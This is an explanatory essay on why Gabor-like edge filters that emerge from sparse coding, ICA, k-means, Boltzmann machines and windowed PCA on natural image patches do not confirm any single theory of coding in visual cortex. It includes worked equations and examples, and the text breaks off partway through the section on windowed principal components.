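# Why Gabor-like filters that emerge from learning do not validate any one coding theory

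## Edge detectors in the visual cortex and the 1996 sparse coding result

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the area at the back of the brain where most signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. Many of its neurons respond to an edge or a bar of light at a particular place and tilt in the visual field. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field reported that a fairly simple algorithm, trained on photographs of natural scenes, develops small filters that look much like the preferred patterns of these neurons. The algorithm learns a sparse code, in which each image is rebuilt from a few active elements of a large set. Quite different learning methods have since produced similar filters, which makes it less clear how strongly the resemblance supports the idea that the cortex also uses a sparse code. A related doubt applies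 to sparse autoencoders, networks that researchers use to extract readable features from language models.

### Receptive fields and simple cells

David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel established the basic facts about these neurons by recording from single cells in the brains of forty anaesthetized cats while projecting spots, slits and edges of light onto a screen. Their 1962 paper, *Receptive fields, binocular interaction and functional architecture in the cat's visual cortex*, defined a cell's receptive field as the region of the retina, or of the visual field, over which light can influence the cell's firing. The term also covers the pattern of light that drives the cell hardest, which can be drawn as a small picture, bright where light excites the cell and dark where light inhibits it.

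Hubel and Wiesel classed 233 of their 303 cortical cells as simple, on four grounds. The field of a simple cell divides into distinct excitatory and inhibitory regions. Light adds up within a region, so a larger spot has a larger effect as long as it stays inside. Excitatory and inhibitory regions work against each other. And from a map of the regions one can predict, at least roughly, how the cell will respond to other shapes. Cells in the retina, and in the relay station between eye and cortex, meet these conditions too, but their regions are concentric: a disc and a ring around it. In simple cells the regions lie side by side with straight boundaries, so orientation suddenly matters. Turning a slit of light by more than 5 to 10 degrees was usually enough to weaken the response greatly or abolish it. Diffuse light did next to nothing, because excitation and inhibition nearly balanced. (The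 maps were less complete than the count suggests. Hubel and Wiesel studied 117 of the 233 cells mainly with moving stimuli, and knew the layout of their regions less surely.)

All this invites a linear model. In the textbook version that Hyvärinen, Hurri and Hoyer (2009), in *Natural Image Statistics*, give, the firing rate $r$ of a cell is a weighted sum of the image intensities $I(x,y)$ plus the cell's resting rate $r_0$:

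$$r = \sum_{x,y} W(x,y)\,I(x,y) + r_0$$

The weights $W(x,y)$ are the receptive field. An experimenter can estimate them by showing the animal a long sequence of random noise images and averaging the ones that made the cell fire. Hyvärinen and colleagues stress that the model is a rough approximation. Real cells do not respond to very weak stimuli, level off at a maximum firing rate, and respond less when a second pattern is laid over the preferred one, even if the second pattern should add nothing to the weighted sum.

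### The Gabor function, and how loosely people use the name

The usual formula for the weights of a simple cell is the two-dimensional Gabor function, a wave that fades out under a bell-shaped envelope. Loxley (2013), in *The two-dimensional Gabor function adapted to natural image statistics*, writes it with eight adjustable parameters. With $\theta$ for the orientation and $\psi$ for the phase, it is

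$$G(x,y) = A\,e^{-u^2/(2\sigma_u^2)}\,e^{-v^2/(2\sigma_v^2)}\cos(kv+\psi)$$

where $u$ and $v$ are the image coordinates after a shift and a rotation:

$$u = (x-x_0)\cos\theta-(y-y_0)\sin\theta, \qquad v = (x-x_0)\sin\theta+(y-y_0)\cos\theta$$

The two exponentials together form the envelope, and the cosine is the wave. The point $(x_0,y_0)$ is the receptive field's position in the visual field, and $\theta$ is the tilt of the bar or edge that the cell responds to most strongly. The widths $\sigma_u$ and $\sigma_v$ set the field's extent along the stripes and across them. The stripes have wavelength $2\pi/|k|$, so $k$ represents the cell's preferred spatial frequency. The phase $\psi$ shifts the stripes under the envelope. At zero phase, the field has a bright bar in the middle with dark flanks, and a quarter of a cycle later it has a bright half next to a dark half, which suits an edge.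 $A$ only sets the overall scale.

A receptive field that covers a small patch of the image responds to a broad band of frequencies and orientations, and one that responds only to a narrow band has to be larger. Stretching the field along its stripes, so that $\sigma_u$ exceeds $\sigma_v$, gives sharper tuning for orientation than for frequency. Part of the Gabor function's appeal was a theoretical result that it achieves the optimal trade-off between small size and narrow tuning.

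Even so, the name "Gabor" usually implies a more specific match than has been shown. Lindeberg (2025), in *Orientation selectivity properties for the affine Gaussian derivative and the affine Gabor*, calls the Gabor function the most commonly used model in the field but works mainly with an alternative, made by differentiating an elongated Gaussian across its long axis. One derivative gives a bright lobe beside a dark one, and two give a bar with two flanks. These shapes look nearly the same as Gabor functions. Lindeberg (2023), in *Covariance properties under natural image transformations for the generalised Gaussian derivative model*, cites earlier comparisons in which the derivatives give a very good qualitative match to recordings from V1. Parker, Hawken and Blakemore (1987) proposed describing cells in the primate cortex with another model, sums of differences between Gaussians.

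The optimality argument also has some problems. *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields*, an earlier paper by Lindeberg, relays three objections from David Stork and Hugh Wilson. Only complex-valued Gabor functions reach the optimum, and a complex-valued function cannot describe a single receptive field. Among real-valued functions, Gaussian derivatives are optimal. And in many cases other functions, including Gaussian derivatives, fit the measurements better than Gabor functions do. Lindeberg has a stake in this because he spent years developing the derivative model, but it seems safe to conclude that the data do not single out the Gabor formula. Not every simple cell looks like an edge detector, either. *Toward a Biologically Plausible Model of LGN-V1 Pathways Based on Efficient Coding* notes that experimenters have found receptive fields without any preferred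 orientation in all layers of V1.

In practice, "Gabor-like" means localized, oriented and bandpass. The filter covers a small part of the image, has a preferred tilt, and responds to a limited band of spatial frequencies. Researchers often judge this just by looking at pictures of the filters, and a great many functions can pass that test.

### Patches, whitening and kurtosis

Learning algorithms of this kind work on patches, which are small square windows cut from random places in photographs. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels is a list of 256 grey values, or a point in a space of 256 dimensions. A training set is a cloud of such points, and what the algorithm can learn depends on the cloud's shape.

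In natural images the cloud is very stretched. Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, so slow, smooth variation accounts for most of the variance; the amplitude of a spatial frequency $f$ falls off roughly as $1/f$. A method that minimizes squared error would spend most of its effort on these smooth patterns. Whitening takes the imbalance out. One common recipe starts from the principal components $y_i$, which are uncorrelated directions in the data, in order of variance, and divides each by its standard deviation:

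$$s_i = \frac{y_i}{\sqrt{\operatorname{var}(y_i)}}$$

Every $s_i$ now has variance one, and no two of them correlate, so the cloud is equally wide in all directions. Rotating it leaves it white, so the correlations can't further determine which directions to prefer. A method that picks out a particular set of filters from perfectly whitened data must do so on some other basis.

Images contain a lot of structure that pairwise correlations don't capture. *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* (Olshausen and Field, 1996) demonstrates this with a picture of squiggly lines. Olshausen and Field first collected the joint statistics of all pairs of pixels up to eight pixels apart and synthesized a new image to match. The lines did not reappear, because a line is a relationship among at least three points. When they instead matched the joint distribution of whole 3 by 3 pixel blocks, the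 local oriented structure returned.

One sign of such structure is that a well-chosen filter gives a response close to zero on most patches and a very large response on a few. Excess kurtosis puts a number on this. For a response $s$ with mean zero,

$$\operatorname{kurt}(s) = E[s^4] - 3\,\big(E[s^2]\big)^2$$

where $E$ means the average over patches. People normally scale $s$ to variance one first, so that the formula becomes the average fourth power minus three. A Gaussian variable scores zero. Suppose instead that a response is zero on 80% of patches and $+\sqrt{5}$ or $-\sqrt{5}$ on 10% each. Its variance is one and its excess kurtosis is two. If it takes the values $\pm 2$ and $\pm 1$ on 10% of patches each and zero on the remaining 60%, the variance is still one but the kurtosis drops to 0.4.

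Kurtosis is sensitive to outliers because it raises values to the fourth power. Hyvärinen and colleagues give the example of a thousand values with variance one, where a single value of 10 guarantees a kurtosis of at least seven, which most people would take for strong sparseness. They recommend less sensitive measures for learning, though kurtosis is still a common way to report results.

### What Olshausen and Field did

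Their model treats an image patch as a weighted sum of basis functions $\phi_i(x,y)$, small pictures that together form a dictionary:

$$I(x,y) \approx \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)$$

The dictionary stays the same for all patches, while the coefficients $a_i$ change from one patch to the next. Any number of dictionaries can rebuild images well. Olshausen and Field wanted one that does it with few active coefficients at a time, and so they looked for the minimum of

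$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y)-\sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma_i}\right)$$

The squared bracket is the reconstruction error. The sum over $S$ is the sparsity penalty, where $\sigma_i$ is the typical size of coefficient $i$, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between error and sparsity. Olshausen and Field tried $-e^{-x^2}$, $\log(1+x^2)$ and $|x|$ for $S(x)$ and got qualitatively similar results.

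Such a penalty favours concentrated activity. For example, take $S(x)=\log(1+x^2)$ and $\sigma_i=1$. Two coefficients of size 1 have a total penalty of $2\log 2$, about 1.39, while one coefficient of size $\sqrt{2}$, with the same sum of squares, has a penalty of $\log 3$, about 1.10. Minimizing $E$ also amounts to finding the most probable coefficients, given Gaussian noise in the image and a prior under which each coefficient is usually near zero and occasionally large.

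The training alternates between two steps. In the inference step the dictionary stays fixed, and for each patch the coefficients move downhill on $E$ until they settle:

$$\dot{a}_i = \eta\left[b_i-\sum_j C_{ij}\,a_j-\frac{\lambda}{\sigma_i}\,S'\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma_i}\right)\right]$$

Here $b_i=\sum_{x,y}\phi_i I$ measures how well basis function $i$ matches the patch, $C_{ij}=\sum_{x,y}\phi_i\phi_j$ measures how much two basis functions overlap, and $\eta$ is a rate constant. Through the overlap term, an active basis function reduces the drive to similar ones. The last term pulls every coefficient towards zero. As a result, only a few basis functions stay active, and together they describe the patch well.

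In the learning step the coefficients stay fixed and the dictionary moves a little:

$$\Delta\phi_i(x,y) = \eta_w\,\big\langle\big[I(x,y)-\hat{I}(x,y)\big]\,a_i\big\rangle$$

Here $\hat{I}$ is the reconstruction, $\eta_w$ is the learning rate, and the angle brackets stand for an average over many patches. The update adds some of the reconstruction error to each basis function, in proportion to how active that function was. Without a further constraint, learning could lower $E$ by making the basis functions enormous and the coefficients tiny, which would nearly eliminate the penalty without making the reconstruction less accurate. Olshausen and Field prevented this by continually rescaling each basis function to keep the variances of the coefficients equal.

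The data were ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest, each 512 by 512 pixels, a small set by later standards. A filter first boosted each spatial frequency $f$ in proportion to $f$, which roughly whitens natural images, and cut off the highest frequencies to avoid artefacts of the pixel grid. The main run used patches of 16 by 16 pixels and 192 basis functions, which started out random. It updated the basis functions after every 100 patches, and they settled after about 4,000 updates, or 400,000 patches.

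The vast majority of the learned basis functions were localized, except those for the lowest frequencies. They were oriented and tuned to different spatial scales, and together they covered position, orientation and scale. Basis functions are the images that the model adds together, whereas physiologists measure receptive fields, which are not quite the same thing. Olshausen and Field therefore also mapped the receptive fields of their model units with single spots of light, much as one would for a cell, and found that they closely resembled the basis functions.

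The learned filters match real cells fairly well, but not closely. Their average frequency bandwidth was 1.1 octaves (an octave is a doubling of frequency), against roughly 1.5 for simple cells. They were also stubbier, with an average length-to-width ratio of 1.3, against about 2. Training made the code sparser, raising its kurtosis from 7.0 to 20, with a reconstruction error of 10% of the image variance. But part of that sparseness does not come from learning. Random basis functions already gave a kurtosis of 7.0 before training, well above zero, because the inference step pushes coefficients towards zero whatever the dictionary contains.

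Perhaps the most telling part of the paper is its tests on artificial data. When Olshausen and Field built images from a few scattered bright pixels, the algorithm learned single pixels. When they used a few gratings, it learned gratings that filled the whole patch, and when they used a few Gabor functions, it learned Gabor functions. Evidently the algorithm does not impose edges on all data, and the edges it learns from natural scenes come from the scenes. Olshausen and Field make the same point, remarking that the result should surprise nobody because natural images contain localized, oriented structure.

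### Sufficient, and what would be more than sufficient

The result was such a success largely because earlier attempts had failed. Several groups had already trained unsupervised algorithms on natural images, hoping to get simple-cell receptive fields. According to Olshausen and Field, none had produced a set of filters that spans the space of images and is also localized, oriented and bandpass. Principal component analysis, for example, gives patterns that spread over the whole image patch.

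Olshausen and Field tested whether "a coding strategy that maximizes sparseness is sufficient to account for" the principal spatial properties of simple-cell receptive fields. They concluded that two objectives, preserving information and keeping the code sparse, are together enough. They added that the model does not yet explain why some simple cells prefer one direction of motion, or how the strongly nonlinear cells at later stages work.

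The experiment shows directly that a linear model trained on natural images develops receptive fields like those in the visual cortex if it preserves information and keeps its activity sparse. That the cortex itself uses a sparse code is a further claim, which has to be inferred from the receptive fields. They support sparse coding only to the extent that they would be unlikely without it, a comparison that statisticians express as a likelihood ratio. The remark about earlier failures is therefore important to the argument. If sparseness were the only thing anyone could find that produced these filters, finding them in the cortex would be a strong hint that it uses a sparse code.

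Olshausen and Field were somewhat torn about how much to claim. In the companion paper they write that the result, which related models had by then replicated, "provides a compelling functional explanation" for the receptive fields of simple cells, which comes close to the stronger claim. But in the next sentence they grant that other objectives, such as statistical independence, may well produce similar results, and they conjecture that the outputs would be sparse in that case too. They titled their longer 1997 follow-up *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set: A strategy employed by V1?*, leaving the claim about V1 as a question.

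The 1997 paper concentrates on overcomplete codes, which have more basis functions than the input has effective dimensions. The basis functions in such a code overlap, and sparse inference uses only those needed for a given image, so a unit's response can no longer be a pure weighted sum of the pixels. Olshausen and Field offer this as a potential explanation for the weak nonlinearities that physiologists see in simple cells, and they derive predictions about how units should interact when an animal views natural scenes. Those predictions could turn out false even if every receptive field in V1 were a perfect Gabor function, because they concern interactions between cells, which cannot be inferred from the filters alone.

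Most discussion of the 1996 result has focused on the pictures of the learned filters. At the time, the filters seemed to be good evidence for sparse coding, because the replications that Olshausen and Field could cite, by Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski and by George Harpur and Richard Prager, came from related models that also impose sparseness. That evidence would be weaker if methods with other objectives, or with no theory of neural coding behind them, produced the same filters. Anyone with a collection of photographs can test whether they do.

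## Edge filters from independent component analysis and k-means clustering

One of the early replications began with a different theory of vision, Horace Barlow's proposal that the cortex reduces redundancy in its input, so that the activity of each feature detector is as statistically independent of the others as possible. Bell and Sejnowski (1997), in *The "Independent Components" of Scenes are Edge Filters*, tested the idea on photographs using independent component analysis (ICA), a method for finding linear filters with independent outputs. They reasoned that if Barlow was right, ICA should produce edge detectors, and it did. The filters were localized, mostly oriented and in some cases Gabor-like, although the stated objective had no term for sparseness.

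K-means clustering, a much cruder method, gives similar filters too, and its success is harder to credit to any theory of neural coding.

### The infomax rule

Bell and Sejnowski write a patch as a vector $\mathbf{x}$ of pixel values and treat it as a mixture, $\mathbf{x} = A\mathbf{s}$. The columns of $A$ are basis functions, as in Olshausen and Field's model, and $\mathbf{s}$ lists how much of each basis function the patch contains. They train a matrix $W$, whose rows are the filters, so that the outputs $\mathbf{u} = W\mathbf{x}$ recover $\mathbf{s}$. Ideally $W$ is the inverse of $A$, apart from the order and scale of the outputs, which are arbitrary.

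Removing correlations does not settle what $W$ should be. The outputs are uncorrelated with variance one whenever

$$W^{T}W = \langle \mathbf{x}\mathbf{x}^{T}\rangle^{-1}$$

and if one matrix satisfies this, so does any rotation of it. Independence is a far stronger condition. The joint probability of all the outputs has to equal the product of their separate probabilities.

Bell and Sejnowski pursued independence indirectly. They passed each output through the logistic function, $y_i = 1/(1+e^{-u_i})$, which squashes it into the range from 0 to 1, and then adjusted $W$ to make the joint entropy of the squashed outputs as large as possible. They called the method "infomax". For two outputs, the joint entropy is

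$$H(y_1,y_2) = H(y_1) + H(y_2) - I(y_1,y_2)$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that one output reveals about the other. Raising the joint entropy tends to spread each output over its range and to reduce the overlap between them. If the squashing function happens to match the cumulative distribution of the true sources, the maximum lies exactly where the outputs are independent. Usually nobody knows that distribution. Bell and Sejnowski used the logistic function anyway, because in their earlier work on separating mixed speech signals it had worked whenever the sources had heavy tails.

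In the form they used for images, the learning rule is

$$\Delta W \propto \big[\,I + (\mathbf{1}-2\mathbf{y})\,\mathbf{u}^{T}\big]\,W$$

with $I$ now standing for the identity matrix. Since $1-2y_i$ equals $-\tanh(u_i/2)$, learning comes to rest when

$$\langle \tanh(u_i/2)\,u_j\rangle = 0 \quad \text{for all } i \neq j$$

Ordinary decorrelation only requires $\langle u_i u_j\rangle$ to be zero. The hyperbolic tangent is nearly linear for small outputs and flattens for large ones, so its series expansion contains cubes and higher powers of $u_i$. These powers make the rule sensitive to the structure in images that pairwise correlations miss.

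Bell and Sejnowski trained on 17,595 patches of 12 by 12 pixels, taken from four greyscale scenes of subjects such as trees and leaves. They whitened the patches, started the weight matrix $W$ at the identity and went through the data 30 times, updating $W$ after every 50 patches. Repeating the training with random starting weights and with unwhitened patches gave qualitatively similar results, but learning was much slower.

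### Filters, basis functions and other ways to decorrelate

Because $W$ and $A$ are inverses, ICA's filters and basis functions can look different. On the original images, Bell and Sejnowski's filters were localized, while the basis functions looked like edges running across the whole patch. On whitened images, $W$ is close to a pure rotation, so the filters and basis functions look nearly the same.

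This complicates any comparison with Olshausen and Field, who published basis functions. When Bell and Sejnowski ran ICA on Olshausen's preprocessed images, the basis functions became localized Gabor patches at several scales, qualitatively like those Olshausen and Field published in 1996. Part of the apparent difference between the two methods therefore came from the preprocessing.

To see what independence adds, Bell and Sejnowski compared ICA with two other transformations that also remove all correlations. Principal component analysis (PCA) makes the filters orthogonal, which gives its usual whole-patch patterns, here waves ordered by frequency. Zero-phase whitening (ZCA) makes $W$ symmetric, which gives a tiny centre-surround filter, one pixel wide at its peak, repeated at every position. ICA's filters are local but larger than a pixel, and they are tuned to orientation and frequency.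 Because all three transformations remove correlations equally well, correlations alone can't explain why only ICA gives edge filters.

The average excess kurtosis of the outputs was 3.74 for PCA, 4.5 for ZCA and 10.04 for ICA. ICA made the outputs sparser, but even PCA's filters, which are waves spanning the whole patch, had heavy-tailed outputs, so much of the sparseness comes from the images. The ICA outputs were also closer to independent. In plots of pairs of outputs, the joint distribution resembled the product of the two separate distributions much better for ICA than for PCA or ZCA.

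The ICA filters matched the cortex less closely in spatial frequency. Most preferred high frequencies, whereas the preferences of simple cells spread over several octaves. Bell and Sejnowski attribute this to geometry, since covering a patch takes more small filters than large ones. Baddeley had objected that maximizing kurtosis would give filters only two pixels wide. Bell and Sejnowski partly agree, since very thin edge detectors dominated among their filters with the highest kurtosis.

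### Where ICA and sparse coding coincide

ICA and sparse coding are nearly the same model under certain conditions, so ICA may not count as an independent route to the filters, based on a separate theory.

Suppose that the sources are independent and each has the probability density $p$. If $\mathbf{x}=A\mathbf{s}$ holds exactly and $A$ is invertible, the log-probability of a patch is

$$\log p(\mathbf{x}) = \log|\det W| + \sum_i \log p(u_i)$$

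Infomax maximizes the average of this same expression, with the slope of the logistic function in the place of $p$.

Olshausen and Field's objective, with its sparsity penalty $S$, simplifies if there is no noise and the dictionary is complete, meaning that it has exactly as many linearly independent basis functions as the data have dimensions. Only one set of coefficients, $\mathbf{u}=W\mathbf{x}$, then reproduces the patch, so the reconstruction error is zero and the objective reduces to $\sum_i S(u_i)$. With $S=-\log p$, this is the second term above with its sign reversed. The first term, $\log|\det W|$, stops learning from shrinking all the outputs to zero, which Olshausen and Field prevented by rescaling the basis functions.

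Even the penalties are close. The logistic function corresponds to

$$S(u) = 2\log\cosh(u/2) + \log 4$$

which is almost exactly $|u|$ once $u$ is a few units away from zero, and $|x|$ was one of the three penalties that Olshausen and Field tried. So although Bell and Sejnowski aimed for independence, their choice of squashing function brought sparseness in with it. They acknowledge as much, writing that infomax with a sigmoid amounts to ICA with an assumption that the components are heavy-tailed. Olshausen (1996), in *Learning Linear, Sparse, Factorial Codes*, drew the connection from the other side by recasting sparse coding as a maximum-likelihood method and showing its formal relation to Bell and Sejnowski's algorithm.

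The same overlap appears in recent work. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (2025) uses FastICA, a popular algorithm that searches for non-Gaussian directions, on patches of ImageNet photographs. Some of its runs measure non-Gaussianity with $-e^{-s^2/2}$, another of the three 1996 penalties, up to scale. To get clean Gabor filters, the paper whitens the patches and runs FastICA on only the first 50 principal components.

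In practice the two models differ. Bell and Sejnowski point out that sparse coding can use more basis functions than the data have dimensions, can ignore directions in which the data vary little, and does not force the outputs to be independent or even uncorrelated. It also tolerates some reconstruction error. These differences would affect what a cortex built on either model does, but they hardly affect the general look of the filters.

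The agreement between the two methods is therefore weak evidence for either theory. It is closer to another research group replicating one model than to confirmation from a second model, and we would expect the two methods to agree whether or not the cortex does anything similar. Bell and Sejnowski took their filters as support for Barlow's idea of redundancy reduction, just as Olshausen and Field had taken theirs as support for sparseness, but the filters are not evidence for one interpretation over the other.

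### K-means on image patches

K-means is a standard way to sort data into groups. It starts with $K$ points, called centroids, in the space of patches, and alternates between two steps. In the assignment step, each patch joins the cluster of its nearest centroid. In the update step, each centroid moves to the mean of the patches in its cluster. The steps repeat until the assignments stop changing. Neither step can increase the total squared distance

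$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t\in C_k}\Big\|\mathbf{x}_t - \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{s\in C_k}\mathbf{x}_s\Big\|^2$$

where $C_k$ is the set of patches in cluster $k$ and $n_k$ is their number.

K-means represents each image patch by a single centroid at a fixed strength and never adds centroids together. This is plainly wrong as an account of images, because a patch can easily contain two edges. One might expect the centroids to be typical whole patches.

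Coates, Lee and Ng (2011), in *An Analysis of Single-Layer Networks in Unsupervised Feature Learning*, compared k-means with Gaussian mixtures (a softer form of clustering), sparse autoencoders (here, small networks), and sparse restricted Boltzmann machines. They normalized the brightness and contrast of every image patch, then trained each method both with and without whitening.

K-means produced sharply localized filters, very similar to those from the autoencoders and Boltzmann machines, only when the patches were whitened. On raw patches, its centroids resembled those found in earlier work on clustering raw patches. The autoencoders and Boltzmann machines were less sensitive to whitening, and their filters somewhat resembled Gabor functions even on raw patches. Coates and colleagues conclude that clustering learns such features easily, without parameter tuning, "as a result of whitening".

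In the follow-up chapter *Learning Feature Representations with K-means*, Coates and Ng (2012) recommend k-means for its speed and simplicity but warn that it works well only with the right ingredients. The tutorial *learning feature representations* (2013) implements the chapter's recipe and lists three of these ingredients: subtracting each patch's mean, equalizing its contrast, and ZCA whitening. In his thesis, *Demystifying Unsupervised Feature Learning*, Coates (2012) found more generally that many feature-learning schemes succeed or fail because of a few easily overlooked factors that often have little to do with the learning method.

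Whitening by itself produces no oriented filters, as the ZCA result shows. It also has some biological justification. Bell and Sejnowski note that ZCA filters approximate the responses of cells in the retina and in the relay station on the way to the cortex, which roughly whiten the signal before V1 receives it.

Coates and colleagues, who were mainly interested in recognizing objects, turned the centroids into features for a classifier in two ways. "Hard" coding sets the feature for the nearest centroid to one and all the others to zero, which is as sparse as a code can be. "Triangle" coding gives each centroid a value that depends on how much closer it is than average, and leaves about half the features active. Someone who saw only the centroids could not tell which code was in use, but the choice of code affected accuracy. On the image benchmark CIFAR-10, with 1,600 features, hard coding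 reached 68.6% accuracy and triangle coding 77.9%. The sparse autoencoder scored 73.4% and the sparse Boltzmann machine 72.4%, so changing the code for the same kind of centroid made more difference than changing the learning algorithm. On another benchmark, NORB, all four scored between 96.2% and 97.0%. Classification accuracy doesn't test what V1 does.

### Why the centroids look like edges

In a two-dimensional toy example, the data lie in equal numbers at four points, $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. The two coordinates are uncorrelated and both have variance $\tfrac12$, so the data are white up to a constant scale. They are also sparse along the axes, since one coordinate of every point is zero.

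Start four centroids at $(0.6, 0.3)$, $(-0.2, 0.7)$, $(-0.8, -0.1)$ and $(0.1, -0.5)$. The squared distance from the data point $(1,0)$ to the first centroid is $0.4^2+0.3^2=0.25$, and the other centroids are all more than four times as far by this measure. Each of the remaining data points likewise has its own nearest centroid. After one update the centroids sit exactly on the four data points, with zero error. (An unlucky start can strand one centroid with no data while another settles halfway between two of the points, so in practice people often run k-means several times.)

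Rotating the data by 45 degrees moves it to the four points $(\pm 0.71, \pm 0.71)$. K-means uses only distances, and rotation leaves them unchanged. If the starting centroids rotate with the data, every assignment stays the same and the final centroids are also rotated by 45 degrees. But the covariance matrix is the same before and after, so a method that uses only correlations could not distinguish the two data sets.

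Sparse coding would give the same directions. If the basis functions lie along the axes, the penalty $|a_1|+|a_2|$ is 1 for every point in the original data. If they lie along the diagonals, each point needs two coefficients of size $0.71$, so the penalty is $1.41$.

Vinnikov and Shalev-Shwartz (2014), in *K-means recovers ICA filters when independent components are sparse*, set out to explain the success that Coates and colleagues reported. They extended the reasoning to continuous data, such as real patches, which do not form four distinct clusters. Pehlevan and Chklovskii (2015), in *A Hebbian/Anti-Hebbian Network Derived from Online Non-Negative Matrix Factorization*, restate the argument as follows.

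Suppose that patches really do come from the ICA model, $\mathbf{x}=A\mathbf{s}$, with $n$ independent sources that are sparse and have variance one. Whitening multiplies the patch by some matrix $Q$, which gives

$$\mathbf{z} = Q\mathbf{x} = QA\mathbf{s} = U\mathbf{s}, \qquad U = QA$$

Both $\mathbf{z}$ and $\mathbf{s}$ have identity covariance, so $UU^{T}$ must also be the identity. $U$ is therefore a rotation, possibly with a reflection, that maps the sparse sources to the whitened patches.

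The argument then depends on two properties of the clustering method. The centroids must rotate with the data, and when the data are the unmixed sources, $2n$ centroids must land on the positive and negative coordinate axes. On whitened patches, the centroids therefore point along the columns of $U$ and their negatives. Undoing the whitening recovers the ICA filters, because $U^{T}Q = A^{-1}$.

The second property is less obvious, but two sources with the Laplace distribution illustrate it. This distribution is a common model of sparse values, and its density falls off as $e^{-\sqrt{2}|s|}$. Lines of equal density for the pair are diamonds with corners on the axes. At a distance of 3 from the centre, the density on an axis is nearly six times that on a diagonal. Points far from the centre contribute most to a squared error, and these lie disproportionately near the axes, so moving the centroids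 there reduces the error most.

A whitened Gaussian cloud has no such corners. Its lines of equal density are circles, so rotating all the centroids together by any angle doesn't change the expected error. K-means would still return centroids, but their directions would depend on the starting point and the particular sample. ICA has the same limitation. *Sparse Gaussian ICA* notes that existing ICA methods all rely on non-Gaussian sources, because without them the mixing matrix $A$ is not identifiable.

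K-means can find the parts of a mixture without a model of mixtures because the additive structure is in the data, and a rule based on distances responds to the directions in which the data stick out. This argument assumes that patches are mixtures of independent sparse sources, which is only roughly true of photographs. It also assumes exactly $2n$ centroids, although Pehlevan and Chklovskii note that k-means finds Gabor filters in practice without that restriction.

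K-means can be seen as an extreme case of sparse coding, with one active element per patch. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) treats dictionary learning, ICA, PCA and clustering as variants of one problem, approximating a data matrix by a product $DA$, with different restrictions on the dictionary $D$ and the coefficients $A$. But if the filters from k-means count as support for sparse coding, the theory they support must be broad enough to include a code that assigns each patch to one of $K$ bins. The filters would then no longer favour the specific proposal that V1 rebuilds each image from a few overlapping elements. The survey describes the emergence of Gabor-like patterns as intriguing, but not as strong evidence that the model matches the biology.

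### Boltzmann machines and similarity-matching networks

Other methods give much the same result on whitened patches. A restricted Boltzmann machine is a network that learns a probability distribution over its inputs using a layer of hidden on-off units. *Gaussian-binary Restricted Boltzmann Machines on Modeling Natural Image Statistics* (2014) trained one with 196 hidden units on 40,000 patches and got filters fairly similar to those of ICA.

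Pehlevan and Chklovskii's own network grew out of k-means. If the columns of $X$ are the input patches and the columns of $Y$ are the network's responses to them, the objective is

$$\min_{Y\ge 0}\ \big\|X^{T}X - Y^{T}Y\big\|^2$$

The entries of $X^{T}X$ measure how similar each pair of patches is, so the network is trained to give similar responses to similar patches, using only non-negative activity. K-means solves the same problem but restricts each patch to activating one unit. The network learned Gabor-like filters from 50,000 whitened patches of Olshausen and Field's images. Most of its units were silent most of the time, although the objective has no sparsity penalty.

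Pehlevan and Chklovskii could not prove that their network has the two properties that the clustering argument depends on, so they checked numerically. They trained a network of four units on two-dimensional data with independent Laplace coordinates. The four weight vectors aligned with the positive and negative axes, and they rotated with the data when Pehlevan and Chklovskii rotated it.

Hu, Pehlevan and Chklovskii (2015), in *A Hebbian/Anti-Hebbian Network for Online Sparse Dictionary Learning*, used a related objective that allows negative activity and adds a sparsity penalty, and they also obtained Gabor-like filters. They wanted a more biologically plausible learning rule. In a single-layer version of Olshausen and Field's network, each connection has to change according to the weights of other neurons' connections, and Hu and colleagues know of no mechanism in the brain that could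 supply this information. Bell and Sejnowski's rule has a similar problem. In the two similarity-matching networks, each connection changes according to the activity of only the two neurons it joins. This is a serious difference between theories of how the cortex learns, but it is not obvious from the filters.

Gabor-like filters can also emerge without explicitly training a network to reconstruct its input. *Convolutional Kernel Networks* (2014) trained a network to approximate a Gaussian kernel, a function that scores how similar two patches are. Starting from random noise, the network learned 256 filters from 300,000 whitened patches, and 197 of the filters looked like Gabor functions.

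## Edge filters from localized principal components and slow feature analysis

In Bell and Sejnowski's comparison, ICA produced edge filters, while principal component analysis (PCA), which uses only the correlations between pairs of pixels, produced waves covering the whole patch. But if each unit receives its input mainly from the middle of the patch, PCA also produces filters that look like edges and bars, even when the input is random noise. So edge-like filters don't require anything that these correlations leave out, such as sparseness. Slow feature analysis (SFA), which looks for outputs that change slowly while an image moves, also produces Gabor-like patterns, and its objective, like PCA's, contains no term for sparseness.

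### Why ordinary principal components are waves

PCA's filters are orthogonal, have length one and come in order of output variance. Along a single line of an image, each filter $\phi$ satisfies

$$\int K(s,u)\,\phi(u)\,du = \lambda\,\phi(s)$$

where $K(s,u)$ is the covariance between the brightness at positions $s$ and $u$, and $\lambda$ is the variance of the filter's output.

Patches come from random places in photographs, so no position within the patch is special, and the covariance depends only on the distance between two points. We can therefore write it as $c(s-u)$. Trying a wave, $\phi(u)=e^{iku}$, gives

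$$\int c(s-u)\,e^{iku}\,du = e^{iks}\int c(v)\,e^{-ikv}\,dv$$

The integral on the right does not depend on $s$, so the wave is only multiplied by a constant, which is the power of the images at frequency $k$. (The complex exponential is shorthand for a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, which have equal variance.) Power in natural images falls with frequency, so the lowest-frequency waves come first. The border of a real patch makes this only approximately true, but it does not confine a filter to a small part of the patch.

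A two-dimensional wave has a direction as well as a frequency, so the principal components can already be oriented and bandpass, but they are not localized. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2008) argue more generally in *Natural Image Coding in V1* that decorrelation gives filters like those in V1 only with added constraints, such as spatial locality or symmetry.

### What a window does

A limited view is a reasonable thing to assume, since a neuron has connections from only a small part of the visual field. The simplest way to model this is to multiply each patch by a Gaussian window that fades out towards the edges. Let $W$ be the width of the window and $L$ the distance over which brightness stays correlated, and suppose that the correlation also falls off as a Gaussian. The covariance of the windowed input is then

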